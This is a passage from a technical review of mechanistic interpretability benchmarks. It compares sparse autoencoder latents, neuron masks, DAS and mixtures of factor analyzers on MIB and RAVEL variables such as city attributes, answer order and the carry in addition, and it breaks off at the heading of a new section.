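Mueller and colleagues describe RAVEL and CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark for linguistic tasks, as having narrower domains than MIB. MIB includes SAE scores for two models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, on city attributes, multiple-choice questions and the carry in addition. No method located the carry convincingly.

There are two sets of multiple-choice questions. One is about an object's color, which the prompt has already stated, so the model only has to pick the right letter. The other is about grade-school science. In both, answer order is the variable for the right answer's position in the list, and answer token is the variable for its letter.

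To separate answer order from answer token, some counterfactuals change both the correct choice's position and the letters. Suppose the base labels its choices A to D, and the correct choice in the counterfactual is second and labeled M. Swapping answer order should make the model output B, the second letter in the base, while swapping answer token should make it output M.

SAE latents scored lower than neurons on answer order in both models and on both sets of questions. The results were closer on city attributes, and Gemma-2's latents beat its neurons by one point on both continent and language. The latents generally scored poorly on country and language. At the best layer, their scores on these two attributes were between one point below and four points above those for swapping the entire hidden vector, which can't separate attributes. On continent, they beat the whole-vector swap by ten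 points in both models.

### Splitting the gap

The gap between DAS and SAE latents combines two differences, and MIB's scores for masks over neurons make it possible to separate them:

$$S_{\text{DAS}} - S_{\text{latents}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{DAS}} - S_{\text{neurons}})}_{\text{DAS's lead}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{neurons}} - S_{\text{latents}})}_{\text{latents' shortfall}}$$

Here $S$ is the benchmark score, and the scores for neurons and latents both use DBM. "DAS's lead" means its lead over neurons. The latents' shortfall is negative when latents score higher than neurons.

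The table's three score columns report each method at its best layer. The last two columns split the gap into DAS's lead and the latents' shortfall.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | Latents | Gap at best layer | Gap averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma-2 | 85 | 71 | 72 | 13 = 14 − 1 | 11 = 9 + 2 |
| Language | Gemma-2 | 70 | 58 | 59 | 11 = 12 − 1 | 9 = 8 + 1 |
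| Country | Gemma-2 | 67 | 65 | 56 | 11 = 2 + 9 | 8 = 4 + 4 |
| Continent | Llama-3.1 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 11 = 3 + 8 | 11 = 7 + 4 |
| Language | Llama-3.1 | 70 | 64 | 57 | 13 = 6 + 7 | 8 = 5 + 3 |
| Country | Llama-3.1 | 64 | 59 | 57 | 7 = 5 + 2 | 8 = 5 + 3 |
| Answer order, color questions | Gemma-2 | 93 | 84 | 65 | 28 = 9 + 19 | 26 = 14 + 12 |
| Answer order, color questions | Llama-3.1 | 91 | 73 | 65 | 26 = 18 + 8 | 19 = 11 + 8 |
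| Answer order, science questions | Gemma-2 | 88 | 80 | 70 | 18 = 8 + 10 | 22 = 13 + 9 |
| Answer order, science questions | Llama-3.1 | 84 | 82 | 67 | 17 = 2 + 15 | 19 = 5 + 14 |

At the best layer, DAS beats the latent mask by between 11 and 13 points on each of Gemma-2's three city attributes. For continent and language, the neuron mask scores about the same as the latent mask, so DAS beats both by a wide margin. For country, the neuron mask scores almost as well as DAS, and the latent mask is well behind both.

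Llama-3.1 doesn't share this pattern. Its latents trail neurons by the most on continent, where Gemma-2's latents were slightly ahead. The two models would probably agree more if some human concepts suited SAEs better than others. But their SAEs come from different collections, GemmaScope and LlamaScope, so the difference could come from the SAEs as easily as from the models.

The best-layer gap averages 11 points for city attributes, with 7 from DAS's lead and 4 from the latents' shortfall. For answer order it averages about 22 points, with 9 from the lead and 13 from the shortfall, so most of the increase comes from the SAE.

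### What DAS's lead can mean

DAS and the neuron mask train on the same answers, so DAS's lead over the mask comes from its freedom to build new directions. If the gap is due to poor dictionaries, the variable lies along directions that mix many neurons, and a good dictionary would have included those directions as latents. DAS's lead would then show how much a good dictionary could have improved on neurons. Mueller and colleagues similarly conclude that directions not aligned with neurons are generally better units of analysis.

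The other two explanations also fit a large lead. DAS may have found a diagonal, like $c+s$ in the color example, or it may have gained only from having more numbers to adjust.

Mueller and colleagues let DAS use an eighth of the hidden vector for each city attribute but only 16 directions for answer order. Its average lead was still slightly larger on answer order, which is weak evidence that the lead doesn't come from having more directions. But this compares different variables, and a proper test would vary the number of directions for one variable.

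DAS's lead can also almost disappear. On the color questions, DAS scores 100 and a mask over neurons scores 99 at the best layer of Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small model without SAE scores in MIB. Averaged over layers, DAS leads by 18 points, so near-perfect scores at the best layer can hide a large difference at other layers.

### What the latents' shortfall can mean

Supervised selection can't explain why latents score lower than neurons, because the masks over both are trained using the causal model's answers. The masks train on the same pairs with the same loss, and the search covers the same layers and tokens, so any advantage from supervision cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

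This makes the shortfall better evidence about the SAEs than the full gap. But a shortfall of zero isn't a good result for an SAE, because latents from a dictionary that contained everything DAS finds would beat neurons by as much as DAS does. On continent in Gemma-2, DAS beat neurons by 14 points and the SAE beat them by one, so the shortfall was −1 instead of −14. On language, DAS beat neurons by 12 points and the SAE again beat them by one. In the other eight rows of the table, the SAE scored below neurons.

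A shortfall near zero fits both dictionary failure and benchmark bias, but a shortfall of 19 is harder to explain by benchmark bias. Neurons don't match human concepts either, so a mismatch between concepts doesn't by itself explain why latents should do worse than neurons. The difference might arise because a mask over neurons can combine thousands of small pieces to approximate a direction that it can't select exactly. Only a small share of the latents are active on any input, so each one that the mask swaps makes a bigger change. But this is a consequence of sparsity and would apply to a poor dictionary as well as a good one.

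A mask over latents also has more entries to train than a mask over neurons. The color questions have only about 100 examples. Mueller and colleagues suspect that this hurt the principal components, and it might have hurt the masks over latents too. But latents also fell 10 and 15 points short of neurons on the science questions, which provide about 9,000 training pairs.

### How much comes from reconstruction error

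Every SAE swap in MIB keeps the base input's reconstruction error, so a mask that selects every latent still doesn't copy the whole counterfactual vector. Write $e_b$ and $e_c$ for the parts of the base and counterfactual vectors that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Swapping all the latents gives

$$h' = (h_c - e_c) + e_b$$

and the result equals $h_c$ only if the two errors are the same. A mask that selects every neuron gives exactly $h_c$.

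The answer-token variable gives some idea of how much this lowers scores. Swapping the entire vector at the last token in the last layer must produce the counterfactual's answer, because the model's output is computed from that vector. The whole-vector swap therefore scores 100, and a mask could match it by selecting everything. At their best layers, masks over neurons score 99 or 100, and masks over principal components score between 96 and 100. Masks over latents reach 90 on the color questions and 89 on the science questions in Gemma-2, and 99 and 94 in Llama-3.1.

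A mismatch between human concepts and the model's own can't explain these losses, because the mask doesn't have to separate any concepts. Either reconstruction error lowers the score, or training fails to find a mask that selects enough latents. Reconstruction error is the more likely cause, because mask training works well on the other two feature spaces.

If the SAE loses as much on answer order as on the answer token, reconstruction error would account for Gemma-2's whole shortfall of 10 on the science questions and about half of its shortfall of 19 on the color questions. For Llama-3.1, it would account for less than half of the corresponding shortfalls of 8 and 15. These are rough estimates, because reconstruction error could have quite a different effect at the layers where answer order is easiest to find.

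Principal components allow another check, because they are a rotation of the hidden vector and don't have a reconstruction error of this kind. Here are the best-layer scores for the variables with the largest shortfall in each model's multiple-choice results, along with Gemma-2's score for country:

| Variable and model | Neurons | Principal components | Latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
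| Answer order, color questions, Gemma-2 | 84 | 81 | 65 | 77 |
| Answer order, science questions, Llama-3.1 | 82 | 83 | 67 | 72 |
| Country, Gemma-2 | 65 | 53 | 56 | 57 |

On answer order, principal components do about as well as neurons, and only the SAE latents do worse. They score even lower than swapping the whole vector, which a mask over latents could almost reproduce if the SAE's reconstruction were accurate. The problem is therefore specific to the SAE, but it could come from the reconstruction or from the latents themselves.

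For country, the principal components do even worse than the latents. Reconstruction error can't explain the components' score, so it probably doesn't explain the SAE's shortfall of 9 either. It seems more useful to ask why a mask over neurons reached 65 when the other label-free features stayed between 53 and 57. Averaged over layers, neurons lead latents by only 4 (53 to 49), so much of the difference comes from one layer where neurons score well.

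### Layers and tokens

Mueller and colleagues report each method's maximum score across layers, so the split at the best layer may compare DAS, neurons and latents at three different layers. Using the maximum also favors methods whose scores vary a lot between layers, since a high score at one layer by chance is enough to raise the reported result.

The average over layers has the opposite problem, because a method scores higher if it produces the right output at every layer, including layers where the variable may not be present.

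Where the gap between DAS and latents arises depends on whether one uses scores from the best layer or averages over layers. At the best layer, the latents' shortfall against neurons is larger than DAS's lead over neurons in six of the ten rows. Averaged over layers, DAS's lead is larger in eight rows, and the two are equal in another. For continent in Llama-3.1, the gap is 11 points on both measures, but DAS's lead is 3 points at the best layer and 7 on average, while the latents' shortfall is 8 and 4. Latents beat neurons in two cases at the best layer and in none on average.

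The token position searched also matters. Huang and colleagues searched only the last token of the entity's name, where they expected the model to have collected information about the entity. They note that an attribute may be spread over several tokens or layers. Mueller and colleagues also searched the last token of the prompt, just before the model's answer.

The results for the country variable in Gemma-2 depend on the kind of counterfactual. With a question about a city, DAS did well in layers 18 and 19. With a Wikipedia sentence that merely mentioned a city, scores were generally lower, and the clearest signal was at the city's last token in the middle layers. MIB's headline score averages the two, so a method could gain points by finding an answer the model has already retrieved, without finding where the model stores the country.

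### Comparing dictionaries with one another

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran a version of RAVEL on a large range of SAEs. They trained over 200, of seven types, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, on Gemma-2 2B and Pythia-160M. As in MIB, they used a trained mask to choose the latents. The main results compare SAEs with each other on eight tests, so they are more useful for ranking SAEs than for measuring the gap between SAEs and DAS.

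Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality at once, did best on RAVEL, and standard SAEs did worst. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than some other SAEs at reconstructing the hidden vector with few active latents, which is the usual way to judge an SAE. Developers who optimize for this can therefore produce SAEs that do worse on RAVEL, which fits the idea that some of the gap comes from how people build dictionaries.

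RAVEL scores also rose as SAEs became less sparse. The best results came with more than 400 active latents per token, while most researchers use between 20 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that strong sparsity forces several concepts into one latent. The four-latent SAE that learned "blue square" instead of color and shape would be an extreme case. But less sparse SAEs also reconstruct better, and they give the mask more active latents to choose from. Either effect could raise the score even if the latents were no closer to the model's variables.

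The selected latents can score well on this test without containing the whole concept. Karvonen and colleagues point out that changing a few latents can be enough to change the model's answer even when many others carry the same information. They designed two further tests that remove latents completely, to check whether a small group contains all the information about a concept. One measures spurious correlation removal, for example whether removing the latents for gender stops a classifier from using gender to predict someone's profession. On this test, most types of SAE got worse as the dictionary grew, while Matryoshka SAEs generally got better.

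### How reliable the scores are

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of SAEBench's tests, including RAVEL. He ran each test five times on the same GemmaScope SAE with different random seeds. RAVEL's Disentangle score averaged 70.6, and a difference of at least 0.4 points between two runs was reliable at the 95% level. MIB scores its interventions differently and would need its own repeated runs, but an 11-point gap is much larger than the noise Chanin found.

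The Cause score is much noisier than the Disentangle score. Two runs had to differ by 7.5 points in Cause before the difference was reliable. Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso, so it can be this stable only if Iso falls by nearly as much as Cause rises. Different seeds apparently produce masks with different trade-offs between changing the target and protecting the other attributes, but almost the same overall score. Small differences in Cause are therefore weak evidence when comparing SAEs.

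Chanin's averages also suggest that selection was a large part of the reason for the SAE's poor result in the original RAVEL. A Disentangle score of 70.6 and a Cause score of 67.6 imply an Iso score of about 73.6, whereas the SAE that Huang and colleagues tested on cities averaged 23.7 on Cause and 81.9 on Iso. The comparison is loose because the model, the SAE and the data all differ, but training a mask clearly doesn't always produce one that swaps almost nothing.

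Repeating a test on one SAE does not capture the randomness of training it. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and computed 34 scores for each trained SAE. RAVEL's Disentangle was one of only seven scores that separated the variants with confidence. On Cause alone, a different variant ranked best in each of the three training runs.

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked for this by training 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. He added an "oracle", a perfect dictionary for the 4,096 most common features. On the test of spurious correlation removal, the oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even at the test's standard setting. When the test removed 500 latents at a time, SAEs that had better recovered the true features tended to score worse. These results cast doubt on what Karvonen and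 colleagues found about larger dictionaries with the same test.

The concepts in this part of the audit were among the oracle's features, so a mismatch between concepts can't explain the points it lost. The scoring procedure itself penalized a perfect dictionary. A benchmark can therefore underrate a dictionary even when the concepts it tests match the dictionary's features.

Chanin could not run this check on RAVEL because RAVEL needs a real language model and questions in ordinary language, and the artificial activations have neither. Nobody knows the true features of Gemma-2 or Llama-3.1, so RAVEL's stability doesn't show that a dictionary closer to the model's own variables would score higher.

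## Experiments that change the dictionary or the scoring rule

If MIB's variables were not the models' own, no dictionary learned without labels should do well on them. Researchers can test this by keeping MIB's scoring rule and changing the dictionary. The strongest test of this kind is *From Directions to Regions*, in which Or Shafran and colleagues replace the SAE with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s.

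### Regions instead of directions

An SAE describes every hidden vector with the same list of directions. An MFA divides the space of hidden vectors into regions, and describes a vector by its region and its position there. For a hidden vector $h$ in region $k$,

$$h = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the center of the region, or centroid. The columns of $W_k$ are a few directions along which vectors in that region vary together, $z$ holds the vector's coordinates along them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Each region is a Gaussian cloud, and the whole model is a weighted sum of such clouds:

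$$p(h) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}\big(h;\ \mu_k,\ W_kW_k^\top + \Psi\big)$$

with $\pi_k$ the weight of region $k$ and $\Psi$ the variance of the noise. Training adjusts these numbers until the observed hidden vectors are as probable as possible. It uses no labels, causal model or counterfactual pairs.

In Llama-3.1, for example, one region covers film and television genres. One of its local directions promotes words about fantasy, another words about sitcoms, and a third words about detective stories.

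To evaluate their method on MIB, Shafran and colleagues trained a DBM mask over the region a vector belongs to and its coordinates there. The mask therefore still selects features using the human-specified variable, as it does for SAE latents. Other label-free methods also learn subspaces instead of single directions. Huang and Hahn's (2025) method splits the whole representation space into several subspaces, but Shafran and colleagues don't include it in their MIB comparison.

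### The MFA's scores on MIB

The table gives each method's score at its best layer. "Answer order" refers to the color questions.

| Variable | Model | Principal components | SAE latents | MFA | Neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma-2 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Language | Gemma-2 | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Country | Gemma-2 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
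| Answer order | Gemma-2 | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Continent | Llama-3.1 | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Language | Llama-3.1 | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Country | Llama-3.1 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Answer order | Llama-3.1 | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beat the SAE in all eight rows and the mask over neurons in five. On city attributes, DAS led the SAE by an average of 10.7 points but the MFA by only 2.4. On answer order, DAS led the SAE by an average of 26.6 points and the MFA by 16.5.

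Small differences in this table mean little. Shafran and colleagues scored the MFA on MIB's validation split and reported the best of several settings. They took the other methods' scores from MIB, where Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for good settings and may have used a different split. Some of the copied scores differ from MIB's published table by up to about three points. In that table, DAS scores 83 on continent in Llama-3.1, which would put it ahead of the MFA. The MFA's lead of 11 to 14 points over the SAE on continent is much too large to come from these inconsistencies.

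The gains also look small partly because the scale doesn't start at zero. In the last layer of Llama-3.1, a swap at the city's token comes too late to affect the output. SAE latents and neurons both score 50.7 on country and 55.9 on language there, so these are almost certainly the scores for a swap that does nothing. On language, the SAE's best score is one point above this floor, compared with 11 points for the MFA and 13 for DAS.

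### Scores at the same layer

Comparing best layers could hide differences in where each method succeeds. These are the continent scores for Llama-3.1 at four of its layers, counted from 0:

| Layer | SAE latents | Neurons | MFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.4 | 58.2 | 80.0 |
| 7 | 59.9 | 66.3 | 57.0 |
| 19 | 70.6 | 77.3 | 82.0 |
| 31 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 82.0 |

The MFA is ahead at most layers, so its advantage doesn't depend on the choice of layer. Oddly, though, its scores are nearly as high at layer 0, where the model has barely begun to process the city's name, as at its best layer. They are just as high at layer 31, where no later layer remains to use a continent variable, so a swap can only change the answer the model is about to give.

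The MFA's scores are therefore good evidence that label-free features can control the continent in the model's answers, but they don't reliably show where the model stores the continent.

### What the MFA learned from

The MFA differs from MIB's SAEs in its training data as well as its geometry. The SAEs are public ones that were trained on large collections of general text, while Shafran and colleagues fitted a separate MFA at each layer on MIB's training prompts. They used 25 or 50 regions for the city questions and 100 or 250 for the color questions.

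This matters because the researchers wrote those prompts around their variables. If little besides the city and the attribute in question changes between prompts, a label-free method will probably find features related to those two. Although the MFA uses no labels, the choice of data gives it a good deal of information about what the benchmark will test.

The data can't be the whole explanation, though. MIB's principal components apparently come from the task's own examples too, since a shortage of examples seems to have hurt them on the color questions. Yet on the continent variable in Gemma-2, they scored 70 and the MFA scored 86.

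The regions don't explain the gains on cities either. Shafran and colleagues found that a single factor analysis, which has one subspace for all the vectors, matched the MFA on the city attributes. A mask restricted to the MFA's centroids did about as well in Gemma-2, with 86 on continent, 64 on language and 59 on country, so either the region or the direction was enough. The single factor analysis resembles principal component analysis, but it models noise separately and kept at most 20 directions, and one of these differences may have helped.

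Localizing answer order requires both the centroids and the factors. The single factor analysis scored only 35% in each model, and the centroids alone scored 39% in Gemma-2, compared with 80% for the full MFA.

One reason why the MFA trails DAS here may be that its local directions are partly arbitrary. For any rotation $Q$,

$$(W_kQ)(W_kQ)^\top = W_kW_k^\top$$

so rotating the directions within a region's subspace leaves the fit unchanged. Training settles on a subspace but has no reason to line up any one direction with answer order. DAS can rotate the directions to fit, and a mask can't.

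### What the MFA rules out

On city attributes, changing the dictionary while keeping the scoring rule the same shrank the gap by about three quarters, as the dictionary failure explanation predicts. This rules out the version of benchmark bias in which continent and language are so unlike the models' own variables that no features learned without labels could isolate them. It also contradicts the claim that DAS would beat any dictionary by a wide margin because it trains on the score.

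The MFA's features aren't necessarily native variables. DBM selected them for their effect on the model's answers, and other quantities that affect those answers could pass the same test. For answer order, the remaining lead of 12 points in Gemma-2 and 21 in Llama-3.1 is consistent with all three explanations.

DAS isn't necessarily the ceiling either, given the gains from non-linear methods that Arad and colleagues report.

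A further test would separate the effect of geometry from the effect of training data. Shafran and colleagues also trained MFAs with up to 32,000 regions on 100 million hidden vectors from general text, but used them for experiments other than MIB. If these larger MFAs kept most of the gain on MIB, the case for dictionary failure would be much stronger, because their features would have been built without the benchmark's prompts.

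### Edits that ignore what a latent means

The reverse approach is to keep the SAE and loosen the scoring rule. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) does this with GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that appears once (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first. An earlier analysis of GPT-2 had found that the model relies on these attributes to perform the task, so they are more likely to match the model's own variables than attributes chosen from the task alone. MIB also includes this task but reports no SAE scores for it.

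Their yardstick is a supervised dictionary that they built by averaging. For example, the feature for "the single name is Mary" is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{single name is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

where $a$ is the output of a part of the model involved in the task. To change Mary to Alice, one subtracts $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and adds $u_{\text{Alice}}$. This uses labels, but unlike DAS it never trains on the model's answers after a swap.

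SAE latents might represent the same information differently. One latent might stand for Mary only when she comes first, for instance. Makelov and colleagues therefore don't require a latent for "Mary". They take the activation $a_s$ on the original sentence and the activation $a_t$ on the same sentence with one attribute changed, and look for a few latents to remove and add that bring the two as close together as possible:

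$$\min_{R,A}\ \Big\lVert a_s - \sum_{i\in R}\alpha_i u_i + \sum_{i\in A}\beta_i u_i - a_t \Big\rVert$$

Here $R$ is the set of latents to remove and $A$ the set to add, $u_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are its strengths in the two activations. An edit counts as accurate if the model then predicts the same next word as when it receives the real $a_t$.

In the color example, this rule would give the four-latent SAE a perfect score, because removing the "blue square" latent and adding the "red square" latent turns a blue square into a red square. MIB's swap fails because its counterfactual is a red circle, so the "red square" latent isn't active on either input.

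The rule could also be too lenient, since the edit in the example replaces the whole vector instead of changing only its color. Makelov and colleagues guard against this by measuring how much of the original reconstruction an edit removes. A good edit is accurate and removes no more of it than the supervised edit does.

### How much of the SAE's deficit remains

The main comparison allowed each edit to remove one latent and add one, the same number of changes as a supervised edit. Standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, and allowing more changes helped only slightly. The newer gated SAEs, and especially top-K SAEs, which keep only the $K$ most active latents, were competitive with the supervised dictionary.

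Makelov and colleagues also tried choosing which latents to edit by their meaning. They ranked latents by how well their activity matched an attribute value, such as the single name being Mary, and edited the top ones. The newer SAEs came closest to the supervised dictionary when the edits ignored meaning, so part of an SAE's apparent deficit can come from how researchers match latents to concepts.

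The difference between SAE designs and the standard SAEs' deficit both seem to come from the dictionaries. Benchmark bias can't easily explain the difference, because every SAE was tested on the same three attributes. Training on the score can't explain the deficit, since the supervised dictionary wasn't trained on it.

But these conditions favored SAEs. The search for latents started over for each edit and used the target activation, while a mask in MIB has to work for all input pairs. The competitive SAEs had also trained on sentences from this one task, and the top-K SAEs had three active latents to match the three attributes. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did even worse than those trained on the task.

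Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes still determine which edits count. Another of their tests, which doesn't depend on attributes, replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much higher the model still scores the correct name than the incorrect one. Standard SAEs trained on the task passed, but those trained on general text did not.

If the dictionary is at fault, failures like the one on general text should appear even when the scoring rule uses no human-specified variable. But that failure concerns what the SAE reconstructs, and it is little evidence about whether individual latents match the model's variables.

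### Formal languages

Researchers can also generate the data, so that they know which concepts produced it. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small two-layer models on three artificial languages: sequences of matched brackets, arithmetic expressions with the operator first, and simple English sentences. More than 99% of the models' output was grammatical.

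A natural way to stay grammatical in the arithmetic language is to count how many more expressions are needed. After a plus sign, for example, two more must follow. Menon and colleagues found a latent that is active when exactly one more expression is needed. They also found latents for adjectives and other parts of speech in the English language, and one active when many brackets are still open.

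Changing these latents had little or no visible effect on the models, even though the latents look like successes for the SAE. Menon and colleagues gave the arithmetic model unfinished sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and fixed the counter latent at its largest value, zero, or the negative of its largest value. The model produced the number of expressions needed each time. Changing the adjective latent hardly affected how often the English model used adjectives.

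The counter latent contains decodable information that the model apparently doesn't use in that form. Other latents may contain the same information, so changing one isn't enough, or the model may represent the count differently. A concept used to generate the data isn't necessarily a variable in the model.

Latents like these might also explain the low Cause scores in the original RAVEL, where a classifier chose the latents.

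The results also varied greatly with the details of SAE training. The table shows how often the arithmetic model's output stayed grammatical when the model ran on a top-K SAE's reconstruction, averaged over dictionary sizes and values of $K$.

| What the SAE normalizes | Grammatical output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.88% |
| Inputs only | 99.76% |
| Inputs and decoder, with a learned offset | 69.14% |
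| Inputs and reconstructions | 0.0% |

The model and the language were the same in every row, so a mismatch between human and native variables can't explain these differences. Menon and colleagues also added a term to the SAE's loss that encourages latents with causal effects. The term uses the relation between tokens in the same sequence instead of concept labels. This often produced latents that were both interpretable and able to change the output, which suggests that some of the original failures came from the SAE's objective. But the study has no DAS scores, so it doesn't measure how much of the gap such a change would close.

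### Concepts with controlled correlations

Training data in which concepts occur together could also produce a poor dictionary. If most science articles in the data are positive, an SAE may learn a single latent for both science and positive sentiment. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with about 383,000 generated sentences, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They varied the correlation between pairs of concepts in the data and trained several kinds of SAE on hidden vectors from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2 2B.

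The first test measured how strongly each concept correlates with its best single latent. Supervised classifiers did much better than SAEs, as expected, because they were trained on the same labels that the test uses. The test also penalizes an SAE for splitting a concept among several latents. Most latents tracked only one concept, but a concept typically needed at least ten latents. A classifier using all the latents could recover the concepts almost perfectly.

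SAEs trained on these sentences did about as well as public SAEs trained on general text, so training on suitable data made little difference, at least for these SAEs and concepts. This is relevant to the MFA, which had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own prompts.

The second test steered the model by setting one latent to five times its largest value. A classifier on the last layer then measured the change in each concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues define the selectivity of a latent for concept value $i$ as

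$$S = \frac{|\Delta_i|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta_j|}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the log-probability of the intended value and $j$ runs over the values of the other concepts. A latent with few side effects has a high score. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model, SAE type and correlation that they report, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. There are seven to nine other values, so each changes by roughly half as much as the intended one.

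The side effects were already present when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training data, and raising the correlation to 0.9 changed them little, so correlated data isn't their main cause. The concepts were also still separable in the models' hidden vectors. Linear classifiers on those vectors detected each concept accurately and performed at chance on the others, though the models' later layers may not use the directions that separate the concepts.

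The steering test is also harsher than MIB because it changes only one latent, even though a concept is spread over at least ten, and sets that latent far above any value it normally takes. In MIB, a DBM mask can select all of those latents, and the swap gives them values they took on another input. The low selectivity scores are therefore weak evidence that the same dictionaries would fail under MIB's swaps.

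## Models whose working variables have been reverse-engineered

Changing the dictionary or the scoring rule can't show whether a model has the variable that a benchmark tests for. For a few tasks, researchers have separately studied what the model computes, so we can compare their findings with the human-specified variable. One of these tasks is two-digit addition, where MIB tests for the carry that children learn at school and several teams have studied how language models add.

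### The carry in MIB

MIB's causal model for addition works digit by digit, and Mueller and colleagues report scores only for the carry:

| Method | Gemma-2, best layer | Gemma-2, average | Llama-3.1, best layer | Llama-3.1, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 35 | 31 | 65 | 54 |
| Neurons with DBM | 43 | 33 | 58 | 47 |
| Principal components with DBM | 44 | 32 | 56 | 37 |
| SAE latents with DBM | 44 | 32 | 55 | 38 |
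| Whole vector | 35 | 29 | 45 | 35 |

Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma-2 results at chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. DAS, which usually leads in MIB, ties for last place on Gemma-2 at the best layer. They think the results differ because Llama-3.1's tokenizer keeps a number like 17 as one token, while Gemma-2's splits it into digits. Gemma-2 also gets only 65% of sums right, compared with 96% for Llama-3.1.

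Even the faint signs are doubtful. Half of MIB's addition pairs combine two random sums. In the other half, the two sums have the same tens digits, but only one of them has a carry. Here is one pair of each kind:

| Base | Counterfactual | Result if the carry is swapped | Result if the answer's tens digit is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17+75 = 92 | 11+71 = 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 17+25 = 42 | 30+47 = 77 | 32 | 72 |

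In the top row, a method gets full marks if it finds the tens digit of the answer, whether or not the model has a carry variable. On pairs like this one, DAS seemed to find the carry in the middle layers of Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues think it had probably found the tens digit instead, because they saw "a total failure" on random pairs.

The average over both kinds of pair hides this. A swap that does nothing gets every pair of the top kind wrong and about half of the random pairs right, for an average of about 25. A feature that held the leading digits of the answer would score 100 on the top kind and less than 10 on random pairs, for an average a little over 50. The three masks scored close to that in Llama-3.1, between 55 and 58. DAS scored 65, but a subspace that held the carry should score near 100 on both kinds.

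DAS still beat the SAE latents by 10 points in Llama-3.1, about the same margin as on city attributes. So a gap of that size can appear even when the model probably doesn't have the variable.

Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations for the low scores. The models may have no carry variable, or they may store it non-linearly, so that, for example, a vector's length matters as well as its direction. The carry was a reasonable guess, since small transformers trained only on addition do learn to carry. But language models learn addition as a side effect of predicting text, and they may add differently.

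### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1 8B, which MIB also uses. All three models read numbers below 100 as single tokens, and each correctly answered between 77% and 98% of the 10,000 sums of two such numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark first looked at how GPT-J represents a number $a$ on its own. Its hidden vectors have one part that grows steadily with $a$ and others that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They added a period of 100, partly because people count in base 10, and modeled the vector as

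$$h_a \approx C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big]_{T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100}$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix. $B(a)$ has nine entries: one for the line and two for each of the four circles. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalized helix.

A model with numbers in this form can add them by rotation, like turning the hand of a clock. In 17+25, for example, 17 is at 7/10 of a turn on the circle with period 10, and 25 is at 5/10. These add up to 12/10 of a turn, the same position as 2/10, so the answer ends in 2. On the circle with period 100, the positions 17/100 and 25/100 add up to 42/100. Even if the model can read this second circle only roughly, say as "about 40", the last digit narrows the answer down to 42, with no separate step for the carry.

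To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's hidden vector with the helix fitted to the right one. They measured how much this raised the model's raw score for the right answer. Inserting the real hidden vector raised it by 8.34, and inserting the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. Using the same number of principal components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial in $a$ raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. When they removed the helix's directions from the hidden vector, the model did about as badly as when they removed the whole vector.

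They also traced the later steps in GPT-J:

1. Attention heads, which copy information between tokens, bring the helices for both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14.
2. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of neurons between attention layers, combine them into a helix for the sum in layers 14 to 18.
3. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

The middle step has the least support. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$, but could not isolate this calculation in the model. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama-3.1 than in the other two models, so the evidence is weakest for the model most relevant to MIB.

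The helix doesn't fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers. Principal components worked better than the helix for division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. A variable can therefore describe a model's work well on one task and less well on another.

### Many small rules

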